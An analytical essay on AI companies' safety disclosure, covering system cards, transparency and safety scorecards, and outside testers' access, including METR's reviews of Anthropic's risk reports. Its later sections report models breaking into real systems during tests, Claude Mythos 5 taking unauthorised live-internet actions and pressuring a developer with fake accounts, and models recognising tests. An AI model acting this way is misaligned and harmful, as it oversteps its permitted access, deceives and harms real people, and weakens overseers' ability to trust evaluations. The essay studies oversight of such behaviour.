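Business customers gave xAI a reason to keep publishing. xAI aimed Grok 4.5 at programmers and office workers, and some of their employers need to review a model's documentation before using it. Before the card appeared, Handy AI's newsletter review *Model Drop* advised against using Grok 4.5 for regulated work that required a system card. xAI wrote in the new cards that their main purpose was to describe what the models could do and where they were most useful. The Grok 4.6 card devotes about 21 pages to the model's abilities and 11 to safety, whereas Grok 4's short card was almost entirely about safety.

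The company can also respond very quickly when customers are angry about something that directly harms them, though few customers have as much reason to care about a missing limit on dishonesty. In 2026 developers discovered that Grok Build, xAI's programming tool, could upload whole folders from their computers, including passwords and private keys. The programmer Simon Willison recorded that xAI disabled the feature within about a day and that Musk promised to delete the data.

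xAI's owners and staff have put less visible pressure on it. Musk had warned for years that AI threatened humanity, but this did not lead his company to publish safety reports for its early models. SpaceX has been publicly traded since June 2026, but like Google it sells so much else that a late system card should hardly matter to investors. AI Lab Watch wrote in 2025 that xAI had only a few safety staff, when the company had more than 1,200 employees, according to *xAI (company)*. That left few insiders who could use outside criticism to win an argument. The best-known complaints about Grok 4 came from people at other companies.

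Legal duties seem to have had more effect than public attention, even though xAI resists disclosure. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes the company's lawsuit against a state law that requires developers to summarise their training data, which xAI argued would force it to reveal trade secrets. Yet in July 2026 it published a summary of Grok 4.5's training data for the European market. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* had previously given xAI a score of zero on disclosure of how it acquired its data.

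xAI may also have learned from the first card that precise statements are easy to attack. In that card, it called Grok 4's biology skills expert-level and its area of highest concern. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the same virology test, within the 60% to 71% range xAI reported for Grok 4, although the earlier test used only the questions without images. This time, xAI wrote that the model's knowledge was below its safety thresholds. It did not give the thresholds, and it had removed the only numbers from its framework six weeks earlier.

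## Public scorecards and whether companies respond to them

Complaints about Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 concerned single releases, and most died down within months. A scorecard can keep up the pressure for longer because its compilers ask every company the same questions and repeat them in later editions. They hope companies will compete for better marks. When the first Foundation Model Transparency Index came out in October 2023, Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* quoted Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, as hoping the comparison would motivate companies to become more open.

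### Three editions of the Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Each indicator is a piece of information that a company could publish about how it built its main model, what the model can do or how people use it. Two researchers score each indicator independently and settle any disagreements. They then send the company its scores, and it can dispute them or disclose more. In 2025, this exchange with companies raised the average score by almost 10 points.

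| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who compiled the information | The researchers | The companies | 7 companies; the researchers for the other 6 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 is the best evidence that a scorecard has changed what companies disclose. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same indicators as the first edition, six months earlier, but this time the researchers asked companies to write their own reports. Companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. They disclosed it in documents written for the index, so the index is the most likely reason they did so. Some also set up internal procedures for preparing the reports.

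The companies mainly revealed new information about the computing power used for training, the enforcement of usage policies and the use of human workers to create training data. Several said they didn't use any such workers. Most of the new information had little to do with safety tests.

The average score fell 17 points in 2025, partly because the researchers added four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged about 22 points. By Wan and colleagues' figures, the average for the eight companies scored in both years fell only about a third as much, from 53 to 47.

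Even the smaller drop is hard to interpret, because the researchers had made many indicators stricter. In 2025, for example, a company could no longer earn a point by saying its language model was capable of "text generation" and had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. The researchers also compiled the reports for Anthropic and Mistral, which had written their own the year before. Reports that the researchers compiled scored about half as high as those from companies, partly because outsiders can't find information a company hasn't published.

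But some of the decline was real, because companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, and in 2025 it named nobody. Meta had given the number and type of chips it used for training, but for its Llama 4 models it gave only the type. It also published no technical report on Llama 4, as it had for Llama 2. Five of the largest developers appear in all three editions:

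| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |

The gap between the best and worst of these five companies shrank from 42 points in 2023 to 15 in 2025. Amazon improved the most after coming last in 2023, while the two leaders that year fell to the bottom of the group. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. If they are right, a scorecard can embarrass the worst performers into disclosing more but gives the others no reason to go further. It doesn't work on every company, since xAI sent no report in 2025 and tied for last place with 14 points.

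Customers seem to give companies a stronger reason to be open than rankings do. IBM, which scored 95, sells its models to businesses and advertises them as trustworthy. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, more than twice the average of the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Business customers take on some of a model's risks when they build products with it, so they have more use for details about it.

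The total score is a poor guide to safety reporting, because only ten of the 100 indicators fall under risks and model safeguards. Only four of the 13 companies, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, published risk test results when they released their models. Those four and Amazon named the outside parties they had hired to assess risks. Google did neither for Gemini 2.5, which fits the complaints journalists and lawmakers made that year.

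Companies' participation in the index has also fallen. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers contacted sent reports, but in 2025 only seven of 23 did. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said that its team was too busy, and another that it did not consider itself an AI developer. There seems to have been no 2026 edition, and the project's page, by Bommasani and colleagues, presents the December 2025 results as the latest. Wan and colleagues expected the next scores to rise because European law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. If scores do rise, it will be mostly because of that law.

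### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, publishes a scorecard that gives AI companies letter grades for safety. The first edition, in 2024, graded six companies on 42 indicators. Tom's Guide put Meta's grade in its headline, *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. Anthropic ranked highest with a C, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

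The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, using sources including system cards, news reports and the companies' answers to a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

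| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Risk assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C+ |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D- |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

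Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI's score of 2.28 was 0.02 short of a C+, and the institute calls it a C in its table but a C+ in its text. The experts' judgement can also shift between editions, and one of the seven panelists was new.

The highest score on the Future of Life Institute's scorecard barely changed, from 2.64 in summer 2025 to 2.66 a year later. The institute hoped to start a competition for better marks, but these scores show no sign of one. The leading companies could still have responded to their grades without scoring much higher, because the experts may expect more of a company as its models become more dangerous.

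Risk assessment covers a company's own tests and those by outsiders. The experts gave the three leaders the same grade, although they thought OpenAI tested for the widest range of dangers. They also found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay their outside testers, which could make the testers less willing to criticise.

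### Weaker promises to pause

The July 2026 edition also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models came close to specified danger levels. Anthropic had previously promised to pause regardless of what its competitors did, but now promised only to consider pausing, depending on their actions. OpenAI's framework now allowed it to relax its requirements if rivals behaved differently. According to the experts, Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its promise, and Meta had also backed away from its own.

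These companies backed away from their most expensive promises while the institute was grading them about twice a year. No grade could make up for the business they might lose by pausing. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both said they supported the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced competitors in several countries stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

Rankings are especially poor at discouraging companies from weakening their promises together, because they can all keep their places. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its promises had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still received a B- for its framework, the highest grade in that area, because it had published more detail than any other company.

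### Whether companies care about their grades

Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, believes that companies respond to public scorecards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quoted him as saying that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He said more than half of them had answered it, whereas there had been little or no interest at first.

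Participation in the survey has grown since the early days, but not recently. Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card* (2025) reported that five of eight companies had answered the previous survey. In July 2026, five of nine did, and xAI, which had answered before, did not. Answering the survey is also one of the 37 indicators, so a company can improve its grade by taking part. Tegmark may well have heard about internal discussions from participants, but he gave no example of a decision that the index had changed, and he has an interest in its success.

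Critics can also question the graders. Axios noted that the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic risks, and that the panel includes several researchers who share its concerns, such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which a company could disagree with even if it ran excellent tests.

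The panel's views probably affect how low the grades are more than how the companies rank. xAI and Mistral also did badly on the Transparency Index, an academic project that takes no position on superintelligence. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because rating projects rely on many of the same public documents and borrow from each other. The institute, for example, took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, a non-profit that publishes its own ratings.

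Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers who publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, change it and add safeguards. Outsiders can also test it without the company's permission, much as Raji and Buolamwini tested face-analysis products.

The objection is fair for some indicators, such as whether a company stops users from removing safeguards through further training. Stopping them is very hard once the weights are public. But a company that publishes its weights can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and Mistral had neither. In the 2025 Transparency Index, companies with open weights scored higher on average than those without, and the Mistral model it scored, Medium 3, was closed.

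### Checking the White House promises

A rating based on companies' own promises is harder for them to dispute than one based on its compilers' ideas of good practice. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, for a total of 480 yes-or-no judgements. A company received a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

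The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last company to sign, scored lowest, at 13%. The top six scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

Three of the 30 indicators concern testing: whether a company tested its models itself, whether outsiders tested them, and whether the tests covered the promised risks. Seven concern what companies' public reports contain. Because each answer is yes or no, a company gets the same point for outside testing whether the testers had a few days with a nearly finished model or months of privileged access.

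The study has two other limits. The companies had promised to report publicly on their models, but not to publish proof that they had kept their other promises, so a company with a low score may have kept promises without publishing the evidence. A high score also doesn't show that a promise changed anything, since the company may already have been doing the work. Wang, Huang and colleagues recommended that companies report what they did to meet each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

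Repeated questioning, it seems, can get companies to disclose more about a neglected subject. A year after the cut-off date for the White House study, Wan and colleagues found that eight of 13 companies had disclosed how they protected their models' weights. They credit the Transparency Index with some of those disclosures. The two studies covered different companies and used different standards, so the improvement was probably smaller than it appears.

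A government can get companies to publish documents faster than a scorecard can. Before the AI safety summit of November 2023, the British government asked six leading companies to publish their safety policies, and all six did so on the day it released a list of 42 recommended practices. In *AI Safety Policies*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues then compared the policies with that list and found that the companies fell short of it.

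### AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch, the blog that caught xAI breaking its own limit on dishonesty, also scored AI companies on actions they could take to improve safety. Its author, Zach Stein-Perlman, described the project in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* and replaced the original scorecard with a more detailed one in May 2025. He wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the project mainly as a collection of information, though he thought the numbers were better than any substitute.

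The site attracted little attention from the general public, and its readers seem to have been mostly specialists. In a comment on *Akash's Shortform*, a forum thread, someone who appears to be Stein-Perlman wrote that feedback from senior people in AI safety had been "overwhelmingly positive". This is weak evidence that the site influenced companies, because the approval came from people who already agreed with the project.

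AI Lab Watch probably had more influence through other people's work than through its scores. For example, the Future of Life Institute used AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research as evidence for the AI Safety Index. Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025. A project that depends on one person can stop at any time, and companies may know that they only need to wait for that to happen.

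### Meta's longer reports

Meta is the most promising case for the view that scorecards change companies' practices. It received the only F in the first AI Safety Index, and in 2025 it released Llama 4 with a thin model card. In 2026 it published a safety report of about 160 pages. The Future of Life Institute's experts also credited it with more internal and external testing and a more detailed safety framework.

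Meta received the F in December 2024, and its first release afterwards, Llama 4 in April 2025, was a step backwards. Meta's score on the Transparency Index then fell by almost half. If the ratings pushed Meta to improve, the effect took more than a year to appear.

Two other changes happened closer in time to Meta's long report. Meta reorganised its leadership, after which the Future of Life Institute's experts noticed a change in the company's attitude towards the risks of advanced AI. The reporting duty in California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The law can explain why Meta published a report, but probably not why it was so long, since other companies under the same law published much shorter ones.

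xAI makes a useful comparison, because it faced the same scorecards and the same California law. Between December 2025 and July 2026 Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the AI Safety Index, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Pressure that both companies faced can't easily explain why they moved in opposite directions. The new leadership at Meta is a better explanation, although the new leaders may have cared more about the company's poor reputation than the old ones did.

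Former employees might be able to settle the question, as they have at OpenAI. But the experts marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which could discourage people from talking about how the company makes decisions.

### Chinese releases without safety results

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, found published safety results for only 31 of 857 Chinese model releases, or 3.6%. This may be because Chinese developers face less public scrutiny. The journalists, campaigners and lawmakers who criticised Google and xAI were mostly American or British, and they paid more attention to companies in their own countries.

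The Future of Life Institute thinks regulation may also partly explain why Chinese companies make so few voluntary safety commitments. According to the institute, Chinese rules require companies to register algorithms with the authorities and assess the security of their services before launch. A company might therefore have results that it shows to a regulator and never publishes. But the national rules don't explicitly cover the extreme risks that Western safety frameworks address, so a company could comply without testing whether its model helps people make biological weapons.

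The count also covers a very large number of releases, and many of them are probably small models or minor updates. Western developers often publish little about those too. Judging how much scrutiny matters would require a similar count for American and European releases, preferably limited to the most capable models.

The evidence on individual companies suggests that scrutiny isn't the whole explanation. Alibaba and DeepSeek averaged 29 points on the 2025 Transparency Index, which is low but about twice xAI's score. Mistral came last in the AI Safety Index even though it is based in France, where it faces European regulators and a free press. Foreign ratings have had little visible effect on Chinese companies. Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that the company was working on a plan for existential risks. Seven months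 later, Z.ai still had not published a safety framework, and its grade had fallen.

Weaker scrutiny probably contributes to the low figure, but its effect is hard to separate from that of having no legal duty to publish. A bad grade from an American non-profit may matter little to a company whose regulators and most important customers are in China.

### Why page counts mislead

Safety reports now vary greatly in length. Meta's 2026 report is about 160 pages long, while xAI's card for Grok 4.6 is about 32. Length is easier to measure than candour, but it may not show how seriously each company takes safety.

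System cards, like the one for Grok 4.6, cover much more than safety. A company could double the length of its card by adding scores on programming and mathematics tests without telling readers anything more about the model's dangers.

Wan and colleagues found that companies' answers had grown longer over the years, partly because the researchers had asked for more self-contained ones. But some of the added text only explained why a company wouldn't disclose something. Anthropic gave the same sentence about protecting proprietary information for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google wrote a paragraph on why it would not reveal how much computing power it had used, but neither answer earned a point.

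A company can describe a test at length and still draw a conclusion that the test doesn't support. In June 2025, Stein-Perlman argued in *AI Lab Watch* that companies' evaluation reports mostly did not support their claims. He had been particularly critical of claims that models lacked dangerous biological abilities. Within months, as he noted in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all saying that their most powerful models might have such abilities. The newer models were more capable, so this doesn't prove that the earlier claims were false, but it suggests that the companies had claimed more certainty than their tests could provide.

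The tests missing from a company's report may matter more than the report's length. According to the Future of Life Institute's experts, no company had run a human uplift trial on the model they assessed. In such a trial, researchers compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help. OpenAI told the institute that some outside testing had finished only after many of its own staff were already using the model, so the results came too late to inform the decision to give staff access. A reader could easily miss gaps like these in a long report, so length can hide selective disclosure.

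Readers would learn more from shorter questions, such as which dangers the company tested for, who outside the company did the testing, when the testers had access and what result would have stopped the release. A company could answer all of these in a few pages.

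## The campaign for outside testers' access, 2024 to 2026

A company can publish a long system card and still do all the testing itself. Since 2024, researchers, journalists and governments have asked AI companies to let outsiders examine models properly, which requires more of a company than publishing a document. Outside testers now have much more access than in 2024, but they got most of it through governments and specialists, and public campaigns played a smaller part.

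### What testers can learn at each level of access

| Access | What a tester can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | How the model behaves for ordinary users | What the company knew before release |
| Early version | Which dangers the company could still fix before release | Whether the final version behaves the same way |
| Version without safeguards | What the model can do for someone who gets around the safeguards | How well the safeguards work |
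| Internal records | Whether the company ran the tests it reported, and what its monitoring caught | Anything the company didn't record or share |

If a model won't explain how to make a nerve agent, it may be unable to, or its safeguards may be blocking the answer. Testers can tell which only if the company gives them a version without safeguards.

Internal records matter most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 10,000 tasks. A tester who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it, and would need to run about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it. Few outsiders can run that many, but a company may already have records of millions of tasks its model has done.

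Testers need access early, whatever level of access they have. A tester who gets an early version three days before release can find obvious faults, but the company will probably not have time to fix them.

### The open letter of March 2024

The first large public campaign asked for very little access. On 5 March 2024, more than 100 researchers, journalists and lawyers published an open letter to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Midjourney, which makes an image generator. They wanted protection for people who tested products already on sale. More than 350 people eventually signed.

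Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and colleagues explained the problem in an accompanying paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. To find out whether a chatbot's safeguards work, a researcher has to try to get around them, which most companies' terms of service forbid. A company could respond by closing the researcher's account or by suing. Longpre and colleagues argued that this risk discouraged useful work, and they proposed two protections:

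- Companies would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed agreed rules for reporting faults.
- Companies would not suspend researchers' accounts for such work. They could let an independent body, such as a university, decide who qualified, and would give researchers a way to appeal.

Many technology companies had already made the first promise to security researchers. Longpre and colleagues wanted to extend it to people who tested for other problems, such as bias and dangerous answers.

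OpenAI made the clearest concession before the letter came out. According to the paper, OpenAI read a draft and then extended its existing protection for security researchers to cover some research on model safety. Publicity from the letter can't have caused this, although OpenAI may have expected some. None of the five companies publicly accepted both requests in the months after the letter. In August 2024, Anthropic offered invited testers up to $15,000 for finding ways around its safeguards, but it chose the testers and the subject, so the offer did not protect researchers studying other subjects.

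In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from a law against bypassing digital locks.

This result was weak partly because a promise not to sue is open-ended. The request seemed small, but a company can't know in advance who will rely on such a promise or what they will publish. The researchers also had little leverage over the companies, because few customers knew about the problem and researchers who give up projects for fear of a lawsuit don't make news.

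### Britain's request for early access

The British government had more bargaining power. At the AI summit it hosted in November 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that leading companies had agreed to let governments test their models before release. On 26 April 2024, Politico reported that this was mostly not happening. OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without having given UK AISI early access, and Anthropic had done the same with its latest models in March. Only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to early access, for some Gemini models.

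The companies had not refused outright. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and that Anthropic was working with the institute on how to do it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to having to satisfy a different tester in every country. Both concerns had merit, since nobody had settled how long a government could hold a model, how it would keep the model secure, or what would happen if it found something alarming.

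Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024, 55 days after Politico's story, and said that UK AISI had tested the model before release and shared the results with its American counterpart. On 29 August, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes published the results of joint tests of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and of OpenAI's o1 in December.

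Politico's story may have hurried Anthropic, but the government's request came first, and Clark's comments show that talks were under way before the article appeared. The two governments had also agreed on 1 April to test models together, which partly addressed Clegg's complaint. A group of US senators probably influenced OpenAI more than the press did. On 22 July 2024, they wrote to ask whether the company would let the government test its next major model before release. Nine days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI was working on an agreement to do that. The senators had cited press reports about OpenAI's safety practices, so publicity contributed indirectly.

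The British institute still relied on companies to give it access voluntarily. In 2025, Google DeepMind, the one company Politico had partly credited in 2024, gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

On 11 April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported, citing eight people familiar with the process, that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test its models. Some testers had only days, compared with months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work. Another thought that OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when its technology mattered less.

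OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can save a lot of time on existing tests, but it helps less with discovering a danger nobody has thought to test for, which was what the GPT-4 tester had described.

The report did not noticeably delay OpenAI's next release, of o3 and o4-mini, which came five days later. METR, a non-profit that had tested o3 before the launch, wrote that it had done the testing "in a relatively short time". METR grew out of the team at the Alignment Research Center that had examined GPT-4, so it could compare its work on the two models.

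In the summer of 2025, OpenAI gave METR more information about its next major model, GPT-5, including its hidden reasoning. In exchange, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. In November, OpenAI described its approach to outside testing in a long post. It distinguished between independent tests of its models, outside reviews of its own methods, and trials by subject experts, but it did not promise testers a minimum amount of time.

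The post addressed the general criticism that outsiders had too small a role, but not the specific complaint in the *Financial Times*. It came seven months later, and in the meantime OpenAI had signed the European Union's code of practice, which in many cases calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models. The law therefore explains the post at least as well as the newspaper coverage does.

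### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

On 27 August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's already released models, with some external safeguards relaxed. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in one factual test, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse.

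No campaign had plainly demanded that competitors test each other's models. Critics wanted access for governments and independent researchers. A competitor has skilled staff, expensive tests and no need to please the company it is examining. But each company knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models, which gave both a reason to be polite.

The companies had done the testing in June and July, a few months after the complaints about Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's shorter tests. General criticism could have made the idea more attractive, but staff beliefs are the simpler explanation, since researchers at both companies worked on the same problems and some had been colleagues. The models were already public, so the testing could not affect any decision to release them.

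### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR got much deeper access at Anthropic, again without a public campaign. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR used unredacted drafts, internal records and employee interviews to check Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the exercise as practice for obligations that Anthropic might later have under its own safety framework.

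In a November progress report, METR (2025) also proposed regular assessments of the risk that people could lose control of leading companies' AI systems. Three months later, it began a trial with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies let METR test models they used internally and read the models' written reasoning. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the report.

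By August 2026, when Anthropic published its next risk report, its models had been involved in several hacking incidents during tests. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that these incidents had led the company to raise its estimate of one risk from "very low" to "low". The risk was that a model with access to an organisation's systems would tamper with those systems or with the organisation's decisions.

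Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misbehaviour it knew about would do little harm, and that severe undetected misbehaviour was unlikely. It added that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop much of what remained. It also listed ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believed.

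Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of this part of the report on 20 October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had read only the internal version, which included passages the public could not see, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither, although METR made small changes after receiving the company's comments.

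Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a reason that weakens as models become more capable. They had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards or in the training meant to make its models behave well.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report would therefore have thought too highly of the monitoring, even without any false statement in the report.

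Preparing for METR's review had already helped in another way, by exposing a gap in Anthropic's own search for break-ins. The company had searched about 141,000 test records for cases in which its models broke into real computer systems, and reported three on 30 July. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, its staff found a batch that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in, from January, in that batch. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

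Public attention may have had some influence on the review of these incidents. OpenAI disclosed a serious hacking incident of its own on 21 July, and on 28 July METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such cases. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced plans for an independent review by METR. But Anthropic and METR had been working together for about a year, so Anthropic might well have asked METR without any press coverage.

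### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

UK AISI found harmful conduct by accident while testing how well models could hack. The institute ran one exercise 122 times with several models, according to its report, quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. In ten runs, a model took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

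The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, and Mythos 5 was running without its usual safeguards against hacking. Those conditions made the behaviour easier to find but make the results a poor guide to how often it would happen in ordinary use. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute found no real-world harm, and the developer the model targeted refused its malicious code. The institute said it would add real-time monitoring and tighter network controls to future tests.

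In October, the institute published a longer investigation. Mythos 5 had used fake accounts to pressure the developer. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. Yet when they asked it separately, it often described such an attack as harmful.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models recognising a test, and the replays can't show how much.

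Anthropic's response was fairly frank. On 31 August, it attributed both the British incident and its own incident to poor operational security and to its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In October, it published its own assessment of the British incident and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Anthropic had been less frank about the break-ins it disclosed in July. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticises a letter in which the company told Congress that those incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Calvin that the company could have handled it better. The retreat may have been due to outside scrutiny or to a closer reading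 of the records. The British case was harder to explain as a misconfiguration, because nobody had connected the model to the internet by mistake.

### Whether testers can criticise a company they depend on

Testers need a company's permission to see an unreleased model or its internal records. If they expect criticism to end their access, they may soften what they publish, and readers would never know. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR can't be a real check, for several reasons:

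- METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and it shares a building with some of those employees.
- It had about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands.
- It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive.
- Ten million dollars of its recent funding came through a programme whose money came from a foundation with links to Anthropic.
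- Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

The funding argument is the weakest. Gyges admits having no proof that anyone intended the money for METR, and METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The social ties are more worrying, since a financial auditor would normally have to avoid them. METR says it tries to reduce such conflicts and discloses the ones that remain. Gyges treats Anthropic's power to end the arrangement as the least important objection, but it is probably the one most likely to affect what a tester publishes.

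METR has criticised Anthropic in public and kept its access. In a May 2026 review of one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports, it wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). METR found that a survey of Anthropic's staff was too small and poorly worded to show much, and that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version.

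Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. It announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), after promising stronger outside assessment in September. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic could not veto the team's conclusions. This improved on the terms METR had agreed to for the October review. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that the company could still require redactions.

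The first results under the new terms came out on 5 November and concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company treated a doubling as the point at which the risk might become serious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report included an estimate just below two and an acknowledgement that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

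In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. They could publish that disagreement, but not most of their reasons for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, a plausible concern when the subject is how to do AI research faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings, so readers at least knew what kind of information was missing.

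| METR's review | What METR saw | Its view of the risk | Its main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, automated research | Report and other non-public material | Very low, as Anthropic said | The evidence did not support the conclusion |
| October 2026, misalignment | Internal report only | Probably low, as Anthropic said | The methods might miss a higher risk |
| November 2026, automated research | Internal report and extensive other data | Low, as Anthropic said | The company might have crossed its warning threshold |

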